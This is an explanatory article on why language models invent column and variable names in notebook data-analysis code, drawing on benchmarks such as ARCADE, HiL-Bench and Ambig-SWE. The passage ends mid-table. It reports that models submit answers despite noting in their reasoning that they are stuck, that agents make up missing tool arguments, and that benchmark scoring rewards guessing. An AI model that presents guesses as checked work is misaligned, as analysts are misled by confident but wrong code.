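# Invented column names and functions in AI-written data-analysis code when the session is missing from the prompt

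## What a notebook holds and what the model is shown

Code written by a large language model can contain invented names: variables, columns, functions or parameters that do not exist in the data, the installed libraries or the running program. (A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue a prompt, the text it receives.) Many papers call such names hallucinations, a word they also use for other faults. Data analysis is especially prone to this problem because so many of its names are local. Whoever collected the data chose the column names, the analyst chose the variable names, and no public documentation lists either. A code assistant that receives only a plain-language request still has to write something where those names belong.

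Much of this work happens in notebooks, which *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (Wang, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common medium for data analysis and for prototyping machine learning. A notebook is a document of text cells and code cells. According to Project Jupyter's manual, *The Jupyter Notebook*, running a code cell sends its code to a kernel, a separate process that executes the code and returns a result. The result appears under the cell as its output, and a number beside the cell shows the order in which it ran. The kernel keeps every variable from one cell to the next, but the saved file contains the code, text and outputs without the variables. Closing the browser window leaves the kernel running, but shutting the kernel down erases the variables and leaves the outputs in the notebook.

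### A small session

Suppose an analyst has a file of bicycle-hire rides, `trips.csv`, with four columns: `start_stn` and `end_stn` for the stations, `dur` for the length of the ride in minutes, and `billed_min` for the minutes charged, which the hire company rounds up to the next half hour. The analyst runs three cells.

```python
# first cell
import pandas as pd
trips = pd.read_csv("trips.csv")
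trips.head()

# second cell
trips = trips.rename(columns={"dur": "ride_min"})

# third cell
by_stn = trips.groupby("start_stn").agg(
    med_min=("ride_min", "median"),
    count=("ride_min", "size"),
)
by_stn
```

The first cell loads the file into `trips` and displays its top rows. `trips` is a dataframe, a table with named columns that the Python library pandas holds in memory. The second cell renames a column. The third derives `by_stn`, a table with one row per starting station that gives the median ride length and the number of rides. A schema is a list of the tables, columns and data types that code may refer to. A database stores its schema where a program can query it, but `by_stn` exists only in the kernel, and no file on the analyst's disk lists its columns.

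The analyst now asks an assistant: "Show the ten stations where the typical ride lasts longest." One correct answer is `by_stn.sort_values("med_min", ascending=False).head(10)`.

Before writing that line, a person at the notebook can read the three cells and their outputs, list the live variables, print the columns of either table and look up the installed version of pandas. This information is the session context. A prompt with only the request has ten words, none of which is a name in the session, so the model has to supply every name in the second column below.

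| What the next step may need | True name | What the request offers | A plausible wrong guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable for the rides | `trips` | "ride" | `df` | `NameError` |
| Variable for the grouped table | `by_stn` | nothing | `station_stats` | `NameError` |
| Column for the station | `start_stn` | "stations" | `trips["station"]` | `KeyError` |
| Column for ride length | `ride_min` | "lasts" | `trips.duration` | `AttributeError` |
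| Column for the median | `med_min` | "typical" | `by_stn["median"]` | `KeyError` |
| Method that sorts | `sort_values` | "longest" | `by_stn.top_n(10)` | `AttributeError` |
| Parameter for the direction | `ascending` | "longest" | `descending=True` | `TypeError` |

The last two names come from pandas, whose documentation is public. The other five exist nowhere outside this session and its file.

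### How a wrong name fails

Python raises a `NameError` when code uses a variable that the kernel does not hold. A column name is a key for looking something up in a table, so a missing column raises a `KeyError`, which Python's *Built-in Exceptions* groups with other failed lookups. `trips.groupby("station")` also raises a `KeyError` if the table has no `station` column because, as pandas' *Group by* explains, grouping by a name is shorthand for grouping by the column of that name. pandas also lets the analyst write a column after a dot, as in `trips.ride_min`. Python then treats the column as an attribute of the table, so a missing one raises an `AttributeError`, as an invented method does. An invented parameter raises a `TypeError` because the method exists but does not accept the argument.

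Code can also use a real column name on the wrong table. `start_stn` is a column of `trips`, but `by_stn["start_stn"]` raises a `KeyError`. note.nkmk.me's *pandas*, a tutorial on grouping, explains that the grouping column becomes the new table's row labels instead of a column unless the code sets `as_index=False`.

These error types don't reliably show that a name was invented, because people trigger them too. Wang and colleagues classified by hand 746 crashes from public machine-learning notebooks; the GitHub notebooks date from 2015 to March 2022. Undefined variables were the most common type, at 17.8%, mainly because someone had run cells in the wrong order or carried on after an earlier cell failed. So a `NameError` can mean that the name is correct but its cell has not run yet. Half of the key errors came from confusion about the data.

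Error counts also understate the number of invented names, because Python stops at the first failure. `df.groupby("station")["duration"].mean()` contains three invented names but raises only one `NameError`, for `df`. After the analyst replaces `df` with `trips`, the next run fails at `station`, and after that is corrected, the code fails at `duration`.

Some wrong code runs without raising an error. Suppose the assistant ranks stations by the median of `billed_min`. The column exists, holds minutes and fits the request, and the code returns ten stations. They may be the wrong ten, because the values are rounded to the half hour, which can change the order. This is a silent error, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the result from a correct answer.

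pandas has silent failures of its own. If the second cell had read `rename(columns={"duration": "ride_min"})`, the table would have kept its old column. By default the method ignores a label that it does not find, according to the pandas reference page, and only `errors="raise"` turns the mismatch into a `KeyError`. The crash would come one cell later, at `ride_min`, a name that the code appears to have just created.

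Using dot notation to select columns causes another problem. `by_stn` has a column called `count`, but every dataframe also has a method called `count`, so `by_stn.count` returns the method. The pandas guide to indexing warns of such clashes. Assigning values with dot notation is worse. *Subsetting DataFrame Tricks and Gotchas*, a teaching page, shows that assigning to a column named `rank` this way overwrites the method of that name and leaves the column unchanged, with no error until something calls the method.

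### When the text of the notebook misleads

Sending the model the whole notebook fills most of the gaps in the table above, but a lot depends on whether that includes the outputs. The line that loads `trips.csv` doesn't name any columns, so if the assistant's software sends the code without the outputs, `end_stn` and `billed_min` appear nowhere in the prompt. If it includes the outputs, the preview under the first cell still lists `dur`, which the second cell renamed.

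*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) calls a notebook's outputs consistent when they match those from running the current cells from top to bottom. The preview meets this definition, but a model that copies `dur` from it will still write a column name that the table no longer has.

Rerunning cells makes the text even less reliable. If the analyst reruns the first cell to load a newer file, `trips` has `dur` again and lacks `ride_min` until the second cell is also rerun. The code hasn't changed, so a model that reads it correctly from top to bottom will write `trips["ride_min"]` and cause a `KeyError`. The execution numbers would show that the first cell ran after the second, provided the prompt includes them.

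Analysts sometimes run cells out of order on purpose. One participant in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) kept several implementations of an algorithm in separate cells to compare their outputs. If two cells define `by_stn`, one with medians and one with means, the kernel holds the version from whichever cell ran last.

Deleting a cell removes its code but leaves its variables in memory. If the third cell were deleted, `by_stn` would still exist, but no remaining line of code would mention it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) describes how such hidden state leaves a gap in the execution numbers. The review also cites an analysis of more than 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub, in which 25% of the valid ones ran without errors and 5% reproduced their saved results. Hidden state is only one of several causes of these failures,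 so the figures show how poorly a saved notebook represents its session, but not how much of that is due to deleted or reordered cells.

Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRANE-LLM* that when a cell crashes, the statements before the failing line have already taken effect, and Jupyter has no built-in way to undo them. If a cell renames a column and then fails while drawing a chart, the column stays renamed. The paper also describes a case where the code is accurate but leaves out a necessary fact. A neural network has five outputs, but the loaded images fall into only two classes, and the number of classes is available only from the live object in the kernel.

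Freund and colleagues measured how common the hazard is in 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Their tool flagged 203 cells that overwrite something an earlier cell reads or otherwise break the top-to-bottom order. Rerunning changed a visible output for 62% of the flagged cells. For another 21%, it changed the contents of memory with no visible sign, which is the harder case for an assistant that sees only what is on the page. These figures describe the effects of a rerun, so they do not give the share of notebooks whose saved outputs were already wrong.

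An outdated output can mislead about values as well as names. In the paper's example, a scientist multiplies air-quality readings by 1.8 to correct them, then changes the factor to 1.85 and runs the cell again. The cell changes the table in place, so the second run multiplies readings that were already multiplied by 1.8. All the names are correct, but the plot wrongly shows dangerous air.

### What counts as a hallucination, and how papers score code

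Papers define hallucination in code differently, and the rates they report depend on the definition. In *CodeHalu*, Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024) define it broadly as code that looks plausible but cannot run as expected or does not meet the requirements. They reason that code has value only when it executes and passes its tests, so hallucinations should be identified by running it. A test suite can then identify them without anyone judging why the model went wrong. But the definition covers very different faults. An undefined `df` is a naming hallucination, a missing key is a "mapping" hallucination, a wrong ranking by `billed_min` is a logic hallucination, and code that runs out of memory also counts.

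Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, count only code that contradicts existing libraries, their interfaces or context that the user provided, which excludes syntax errors. They measure this by counting `AttributeError`, `TypeError` and, for failed imports, `ImportError` and `ModuleNotFoundError`. This count leaves out undefined variables and missing columns accessed with square brackets, even when they fit the definition, and can include a `TypeError` whose cause does not fit it.

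*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 60 papers, describes the line between hallucination and ordinary mistake as an open problem. It defines hallucinated code as relying on "fabricated, non-existent, or context-unsupported elements", but its categories include a bubble sort delivered in place of a merge sort, even though nothing in that code is fabricated.

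From here on, "invented name" has the narrow sense of a reference to something that does not exist in the session, whatever the prompt contains. If a model receives a ten-word prompt and writes `df`, it contradicts nothing in the prompt, so a definition based on the prompt might excuse it, but the analyst still gets a `NameError`. Library versions are also part of the session. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give the example of `tf.Session`, which was a correct name in TensorFlow 1 but fails in TensorFlow 2. Choosing `billed_min` is a silent error, not an invented name. A rate based on the broad definition would include it, so that rate cannot be compared with a count of invented names.

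Two scores recur in the experiments. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k generated answers is correct, usually meaning that it passes a set of tests; pass@1 allows a single attempt. Execution accuracy is the share of problems whose generated code runs and gives the same result as a reference solution. Neither score shows why an answer failed, so using an invented column counts the same as choosing the wrong real one.

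Some papers also report the execution rate, the share of answers that run, whether or not their output is correct. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that 76.8% of answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, ran on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems. Only 47.7% were correct, so nearly three in ten ran but were wrong.

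## Why a model writes a name it has not been shown

A language model produces an invented column name the same way it produces a correct one. It writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The surrounding software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

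### Completing `df['`

Suppose a user sends the request from the bicycle-hire session, "Show the ten stations where the typical ride lasts longest", without the notebook. The model has written as far as `df['` and must now name the column for ride length. The request contains "ride" and "lasts", and the training data contains a lot of public code that uses names like `duration` for columns recording how long something took. To illustrate with made-up numbers, the model might give `duration` a probability of 45%, `ride_duration` 15%, `trip_duration` 12% and the true name, `ride_min`, 0.1%. Always choosing the most likely name would not help, because the model would then write `duration` every time.

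Once a model has written `df['`, it has to supply a column name. Python has no token for "name unknown", and closing the quotation mark immediately gives `df['']`, which is also a wrong name. Before opening the bracket, the model could have asked the analyst or written `df.columns`, which lists the table's columns. After it guesses a name such as `duration`, the guess becomes part of the context for every later token, so the model tends to reuse it, and the finished script looks as if its writer had read the table.

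Most requests need several names. If a task needs four and the model has, for illustration, a 70% chance of guessing each one correctly, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right is about 24% (0.7⁴). Real guesses are rarely independent. If the file is a famous public dataset, the model may have learned all its columns together, which could raise the chance of getting all four right to as much as 70%. For an analyst's own abbreviations, 70% per name is far too high.

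More training does not remove errors about facts that follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, leads to errors even if the text contains none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

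No rule decides between `start_stn` and `from_station`, just as no rule decides a person's birthday. But a person has one birthday, while the right column name for the same ten-word request changes from session to session. Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone and leave "hidden context" for later work, so their theorem covers unseen column names only by analogy. Column names are arguably a worse case than birthdays, since no amount of public text will contain a name that somebody made up this morning.

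### Absent, lost or out of date

A model can write a wrong name because the correct one is absent from the prompt, as in the example above. It can also fail to use a name that is in the prompt, as when the prompt includes the cell that renames `dur` and the model still writes `dur`. Or the model may have learned something wrong or outdated about a library, as with `tf.Session` in TensorFlow 2. All three produce similar error messages but need different remedies.

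In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) measured absent and lost information separately. One part of their benchmark uses logs of an AI agent working on 110 software tasks in a Linux terminal. They showed each model up to 60,000 characters of log and asked 529 questions whose answers a program could check. Some questions were about a value in the current output, and others were about a value that the model had to follow through several earlier outputs. Another group could not be answered from the log, and the correct reply was to say so.

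| Model, tested in 2026 | Errors: value in current output | Errors: value tracked through earlier outputs | Errors: log insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 8.6% | 5.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 10.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 34.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 57.4% | 53.8% |

GPT-4o-mini did badly on everything. GPT-5.5 almost never misread a visible value, yet it gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the questions that had none, about eight times its error rate for tracked values. This is the best evidence here that absence is a separate problem, which better reading does not fix. The comparison between models is less reliable, because the reasoning models had 16,384 tokens and the others 256. Liu and colleagues also cut the middle out of the longest logs, so a few "lost" values may have been absent. And the models were answering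 questions about a log, where they could reply "cannot determine", an option that code does not offer.

The same benchmark has a case of lost information that closely parallels the outdated table preview. In one of its simulated grid worlds, objects drift along a river while a notice board shows where they used to be. Models tended to answer from the board instead of working out the current positions. Layout also affected accuracy. GPT-4o made errors on 6.8% of questions when the scene was given as a list of objects and on 13.6% when it was drawn as a grid. It is reasonable to guess that a plain list of columns would likewise work better than a printed table, but this experiment did not test that.

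Tian and colleagues found undefined names in model-written code for programming-contest problems, where there is no hidden session and the program has to define its own variables. One failed answer loops up to `N` without defining it. In their category for undefined variables and non-existent attributes, which contains 1,323 samples, GPT-4 (2023) failed in this way 27.7% of the time, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) 9.1% and LLaMA-2-7B (2023) 78.5%. These rates are high partly because the benchmark was built from problems on which many models had already failed.

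Tian and colleagues propose three potential causes of such naming errors. Models have trouble connecting a variable's use to a definition far back in the text, nothing in the generation process checks identifiers against earlier definitions, and knowledge of external libraries does not reach the model in time. All three are plausible, but the researchers do not test whether changing any of them changes the errors.

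There is even less evidence on outdated library knowledge. Liu and colleagues include only 21 questions, out of 529, on which a model might rely on what it learned about a command or library in training instead of the behaviour recorded in the log. Rarely used library functions, covered in a later section, are a better test. Gao and colleagues expect more invention wherever code depends on private codebases or proprietary interfaces, because models have had little exposure to them. These cases combine information missing from the prompt with weak library knowledge, and an analyst's session is an extreme example.

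Adding the true name to the prompt and running the test again is a practical way to tell the causes apart. If the error disappears, the cause was the missing name, and if it remains, the model lost track of the name or used something it had learned instead. The experiments in the following sections use versions of this method, including the Oracle test, in which models invented table names when they weren't given the schema.

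### Does anything inside the model mark the gap?

If a model had an internal sign that `duration` was a guess, software could catch the name before the code ran. Interpretability researchers look for such signs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and output. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations help predict whether a factual answer is accurate. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) proposes a mechanism that governs whether a model commits to an answer or abstains, and reports results for ten open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

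These results make it plausible that the model internally represents a column name copied from the prompt differently from one it has made up, but they don't establish it. A direct test would be to send the same request with and without the column list and compare the activations just after `df['`.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) provides some indirect behavioural evidence by testing models on logic problems with necessary facts missing. The models nearly always noticed that something was missing, classifying only 0.6% of these problems as complete. They were much worse at judging how much was missing and at identifying which facts they needed. Identifying the missing fact matters more for a coding assistant, because noticing that a request is vague does not identify the token after `df['` as the risky one.

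### Why guessing pays

A model that can detect missing information may still guess if training rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, because of how benchmarks award points. Suppose a model's answer is correct with probability *p*. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing has an expected score of *p* and abstaining has a score of 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

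Now let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the instructions state. The expected score of a guess becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. So guessing beats abstaining only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with *t* = 0.9 it is 9. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

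In the four-name example, the script has a 24% chance of having every name right, so its expected score under ordinary grading is 0.24 and the model should write it. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong script, the expected score is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, and the model should ask or abstain.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a software project pass the project's tests. Under pass@k and execution accuracy, a model that replies "Which column holds the ride length?" also scores zero, the same as one whose code crashes. Pass@k rewards guessing even more when k is larger than 1. If three attempts at the four-name task were independent, at least one would be right 56% of the time.

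The mathematical result is certain, and it applies to unseen column names even though the theorem about pretraining doesn't. It requires only that the test-taker be unsure, for whatever reason, which answer the grader will accept. The claims that developers tuned their models toward such benchmarks, and that the models guess as a result, are arguments about how the field works, which the proof cannot establish. Models may also guess because they imitate public code, in which programmers seldom stop halfway to ask a question.

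### What running the code changes

A missing column raises a `KeyError` within a second, whereas a wrong birthday can go unnoticed for years, so a wrong guess does less harm in a notebook. If a failed run does only a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good, the penalty is 0.1 and the threshold *t* falls to about 9%. A guess with a 24% chance of success is then worth trying. Some guessing in a notebook is therefore sensible, regardless of any fault in benchmarks.

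Guessing is still a poor choice when the model can check the names. In the four-name example, the model gets 1.2 names wrong on average. Python stops at the first failure, so each wrong name causes a separate failed run, and a message such as `KeyError: 'station'` repeats the wrong name without giving the right one. A single line, `trips.columns`, lists every column of that table. The scoring argument compares answering with abstaining and leaves out the option of checking first. Kalai and colleagues do discuss models that can search, and they point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't settle the answer.

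An assistant without access to the kernel can write `trips.columns` for the analyst to run, but its turn then ends without an answer to the question, and a benchmark that allows only one turn will score that as a failure.

Running the code also exposes only some wrong guesses. It catches `trips.duration` but not a ranking by `billed_min`, which runs without an error but uses the wrong column and can harm whoever acts on it. An invented name is often the safer mistake for the analyst, and a model that has learned to avoid crashes without learning which column is meant could do more harm than one that crashes. This is a reason to be wary of relying on execution alone, though how often it happens has to be measured.

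### Asking instead of guessing

Experiments since 2025 have measured whether models ask for missing information when a coding request is incomplete. They mostly concern software projects and databases, and the missing information is often a requirement that only a person can supply. A column name is different because the assistant can usually look it up. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a file's location, which an agent can find in the project, from the behaviour the user expects, which it often cannot.

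Researchers took 500 issues, which are written reports of faults or missing features, from a version of SWE-bench and had GPT-4o shorten each one until important details were missing. A second model played the user and answered the agents' questions from the full text. When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, the agents almost never asked any. In another test, the researchers mixed full and shortened issues and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

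| Model | Failed to ask about a shortened issue, neutral prompt | Same, strong encouragement | Asked about a complete issue, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (2025) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 57% | 6% | 93% |

Even the neutral prompt included permission to ask questions. Strong encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, including issues with nothing missing, but did not change Qwen's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished incomplete issues from complete ones best under strong encouragement, with 89% accuracy compared with 74% under the neutral prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved from 60% to 76% under strong encouragement, but reached 84% with a milder prompt. When it had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its success rate on the full issues,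 so the answers were useful to it. The Claude Sonnet models also tended to explore the project first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. It would be right to look for column names in the project before asking about them, too.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is closer to data analysis. In half of its 300 tasks, an agent has to write a SQL query. Annotators removed several facts from each task or made them vague, and the agent could inspect the schema, run queries and ask a simulated colleague questions. With all the facts supplied, four models solved between 86% and 91% of the SQL tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide whether to ask, the figures ranged from 5% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 39% for Claude Opus 4.6.

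That fall is partly due to task selection, since the researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking. The share of gaps each model asked about is more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Many gaps were about the meaning of real data. One task involved "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another had seven similar rating columns without specifying which held the overall rating. An analyst choosing between `ride_min` and `billed_min` has the same kind of problem.

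Trinh and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request and let it ask questions, but withheld the schema, the data and the business rules. It found 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. They attribute the drop to many gaps becoming apparent only after the agent has seen the relevant table or rule. The scoring may exaggerate the drop, because the simulated colleague recognised only questions about the planted gaps, and a question about column names would have counted as irrelevant. Still, an assistant without the schema may fail to ask which duration is meant because it does not know that there are two.

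Models also sometimes noticed a gap without asking about it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded on a wrong belief without any sign of doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a result from an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, that is closer to invented names. When a request left out an argument that a tool needed, agents tended to make one up instead of asking for it.

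More reasoning before answering does not reliably help a model notice missing information. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted details from 419 programming problems and let six models either ask one question at a time or return code. Extra reasoning improved the code but only marginally improved the models' ability to find what was missing, and performance fell sharply as the number of gaps in a problem grew. In the terminal test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised unanswerable questions best at its "high" reasoning setting, with 84.3% correct, but did worse at the low, medium and highest settings than with no reasoning.

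Coding agents can complete many more tasks when they question the client first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from paid freelance software jobs and instructed agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contact, 49% after asking its own questions and 75% with the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Because the agents were told to ask, these results measure how well they ask and use the answers, not whether they would have asked unprompted. The models also made some mistakes about information the client had given them. When the researchers questioned nine models about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, the models' error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.4%.

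Training can change a model's habit of guessing. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. On new tasks the model asked better questions and solved more problems. Training on SQL tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This fits the scoring argument, since changing the rewards changed how often the model guessed, but it doesn't prove that ordinary scoring created the habit. The training tasks also rewarded questions to a person, and the same method hasn't been tested for teaching a model to print a table's columns before using one.

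## Withholding earlier cells and column lists: the ARCADE notebook benchmark

In *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2023) directly measured the effect of missing names. They removed column lists from the prompt in one experiment and earlier notebook cells in another, then counted the extra failures. Their benchmark, ARCADE, has 1,078 problems from 131 notebooks, and its reference answers use pandas. They ran both experiments on PaChiNCo, a Google model from 2022, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the scores, which are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

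### Old and new notebooks

Google hired freelance data scientists to write the problems. For 417 of them, the freelancers took working code from notebooks on GitHub and wrote the request that the code answers. For the other 661, they started new notebooks about 70 tables that had appeared on Kaggle since February 2022, which made it unlikely that a model had seen the answers in training. The new problems are harder, and their solutions average 5.8 calls to pandas functions, compared with 4.3 for problems from the existing notebooks.

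The requests are about a tenth as long as those in DS-1000. The instructions also encouraged the freelancers to describe columns instead of naming them, for example by writing "convert all binary columns to bool". A request therefore often describes what a column means without giving its name, as "lasts" does in the bicycle example.

Some requests continue an earlier one. In one notebook, the analyst asks in which year the most played game was added, and then asks about each month "in that year". Without the first request, even a complete list of columns would not show which year the analyst means.

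The researchers scored each answer by running it and comparing its output with the reference output. A table passed if it contained every column of values in the reference table, even if it had extra columns or different column names.

### What the prompt contained

PaChiNCo has 62 billion parameters. Google started from PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on Python files and then on 3.8 million notebooks. The model continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers turned each notebook into one Python file with a marker line between cells. In ARCADE's format, the bicycle session would look like this:

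```python
# In[ ]:
import pandas as pd
trips = pd.read_csv("trips.csv")

# In[ ]:
# Schema of Dataframes:
# Columns in trips with example values:
# start_stn (Canal St), end_stn (Mill Ln), dur (17), billed_min (30)

# In[ ]:
trips = trips.rename(columns={"dur": "ride_min"})

# In[ ]:
by_stn = trips.groupby("start_stn").agg(
    med_min=("ride_min", "median"),
    count=("ride_min", "size"),
)

# In[ ]:
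# Show the ten stations where the typical ride lasts longest.

# In[ ]:
```

The model writes its answer after the last marker. The researchers added the second cell, which lists each column of a table loaded from a file, with one sample value in brackets. Tables that the analyst derives later, such as `by_stn`, get no description, and the description of `trips` still lists `dur` after the next cell renames that column.

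The prompt could hold 900 tokens of notebook. If a notebook was longer, the researchers dropped its oldest cells but always kept the column description. They also included the reference solutions to earlier requests, so PaChiNCo never had to build on its own mistakes. Its task would be harder if an analyst accepted a flawed answer and carried on.

### Removing the column description

In one experiment, Yin and colleagues deleted the column description and left the earlier cells in place.

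| PaChiNCo (2022) | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notebooks, with column description | 18.0% | 30.5% | 47.7% |
| New notebooks, without it | 13.0% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Existing notebooks, with column description | 48.9% | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Existing notebooks, without it | 44.2% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

In the published paper, the deletion lowered the success rate with 30 attempts by 11.6 percentage points on new notebooks and only 3.3 on existing ones. The preprint, by Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), covered 1,082 problems and supports the same conclusion. There, the success rate fell from 48.6% to 37.2% on new notebooks and from 78.3% to 75.5% on existing ones.

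Memorised notebooks could explain much of the difference, because a model trained on many analyses of a famous dataset can write its column names without a list. Most of the GitHub notebooks date from 2019 or earlier, and the preprint describes some of them as popular tutorials. Before training PaChiNCo on notebooks, the researchers removed about 350,000 that contained a cell similar to one in the benchmark. But PaLM had already been trained on web pages and source code, which may have included copies of these notebooks.

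The problems from existing notebooks are also easier, and a shorter solution probably uses fewer columns, which leaves fewer names to guess. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the higher scores, because PaChiNCo still generally did better on the existing notebooks among problems whose solutions use a similar number of pandas calls.

Another possible reason is that the existing notebooks contain more code to copy names from. At least 15 cells come before the request in 55% of the problems from existing notebooks, compared with 28% of those from new notebooks. The 900-token limit would have cut many of those cells, so the extra code may have had only a small effect.

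The contrast between existing and new notebooks also depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, deleting the column list lowered scores by similar amounts, 4.7 points on existing notebooks and 5.0 on new ones. Those drops are about a tenth of the original successes on existing notebooks and more than a quarter on new ones. With thirty attempts, a model has many chances to guess the familiar column names of a public dataset, but an analyst usually wants the first suggestion to work. Pass@30 therefore understates how much the column list matters in practice on familiar data.

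The experiment has two limits as a measure of invented names. The description contains sample values as well as column names, so deleting it removes both. The CoCoNote experiment in the next section separates them. The earlier cells also still mention any column that an earlier solution used, so the model lost only part of the column list.

Yin and colleagues also tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, another 2022 model, which solved 54.7% of the new problems within 30 attempts. They found it better than PaChiNCo at interpreting descriptions of complex tables. This suggests that a stronger model would gain more from the column list, but they did not test code-davinci-002 without the list.

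### Removing earlier cells

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the column description and varied the number of cells in the prompt. With one cell, which held the request, pass@30 was 17% on new notebooks and 44% on existing ones. With three cells, it rose to 36% and 72%. The gains levelled off at five to seven cells.

These counts include the current and earlier requests, each of which takes up one cell, so three cells can be as little as the current request, the previous request and the code that answered it. A single earlier step of the analysis could therefore be enough to double the score on new notebooks. Much older material added little. Raising the prompt limit to 2,100 tokens increased pass@30 on new notebooks only from 47.7% to 49.3%.

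Compared with the full prompt, removing the earlier cells lowered scores by about 31 points on new notebooks and 34 on existing ones. Removing the column description lowered them far less on both. The contrast is sharpest on existing notebooks, where the model apparently needed the code but not a list of columns. Familiarity with a public dataset can supply its column names, but it helps much less with the name an analyst gave to a filtered copy of the table.

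The errors support this reading. When the prompt contained only the request and the column description, most failures came from variables that the solution needed but the prompt did not mention. As the researchers added cells to the prompt, `NameError` became much rarer. `KeyError` also became less common, since earlier code shows which columns a table has and how the analyst uses them.

Not all of the 31 points are due to names, however. A model given every variable and column name but no earlier cells would still fail some problems, because those cells also show what phrases such as "that year" refer to and what form of answer the analyst has accepted before. Yin and colleagues read 100 requests closely and found that about half did not fully specify the expected output. Earlier requests in the same notebook resolved the ambiguity in a quarter of those.

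### Errors that remained with the full prompt

Even with the column description and the earlier cells, PaChiNCo failed on most of the new problems on the first attempt. About 35% of its wrong answers crashed, and the other 65% ran but gave the wrong output. The most common crashes were `KeyError` and `AttributeError`, caused by references to columns or row labels that did not exist. More than half of these involved grouping.

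Some of the invented column names look like guesses based on the wording of the request. When asked how many new users had signed up in each year since 2000, PaChiNCo wrote `df_users.signupdate`. The actual column was `Customer Since`.

Other crashes came from misusing real columns. PaChiNCo compared a text column with a number, which raised a `TypeError`, and filtered a table on a text column with missing values, which raised a `ValueError`. The model needed information about the columns' contents to avoid these errors, so better column names would not have prevented them.

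Yin and colleagues also read 50 of the answers that ran but were wrong. They attributed 43% to problems that needed complex reasoning or data transformation, 26% to misread requests, 19% to requests that left the output unclear, and the remaining 12% to faults in the scoring or the reference answers. One request was for hotels whose ranking had worsened since 2021. PaChiNCo used real columns but subtracted them in the wrong order, so its code would list hotels whose ranking had improved.

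Vague requests accounted for more failures than one might infer from that 19%. The freelancers had added wording to 136 of the new problems to specify the form of the output. When the researchers removed that wording, pass@30 on these problems fell from 46.5% to 27.8%. That 18.7-point drop is larger than the one from deleting the column description across all the new problems, although the two figures cover different sets of problems.

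Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, found a different mix of crashes. Their benchmark, ExeDS, has 534 problems from 278 GitHub notebooks, with solutions of at most five lines. Each prompt contained the three preceding cells and a line of code listing the table's columns. The researchers sorted 154 crashes by JuPyT5, a model that had trained on notebooks:

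| Cause of crash, JuPyT5 (2022) | Share |
|---|---|
| Undefined variable | 45% |
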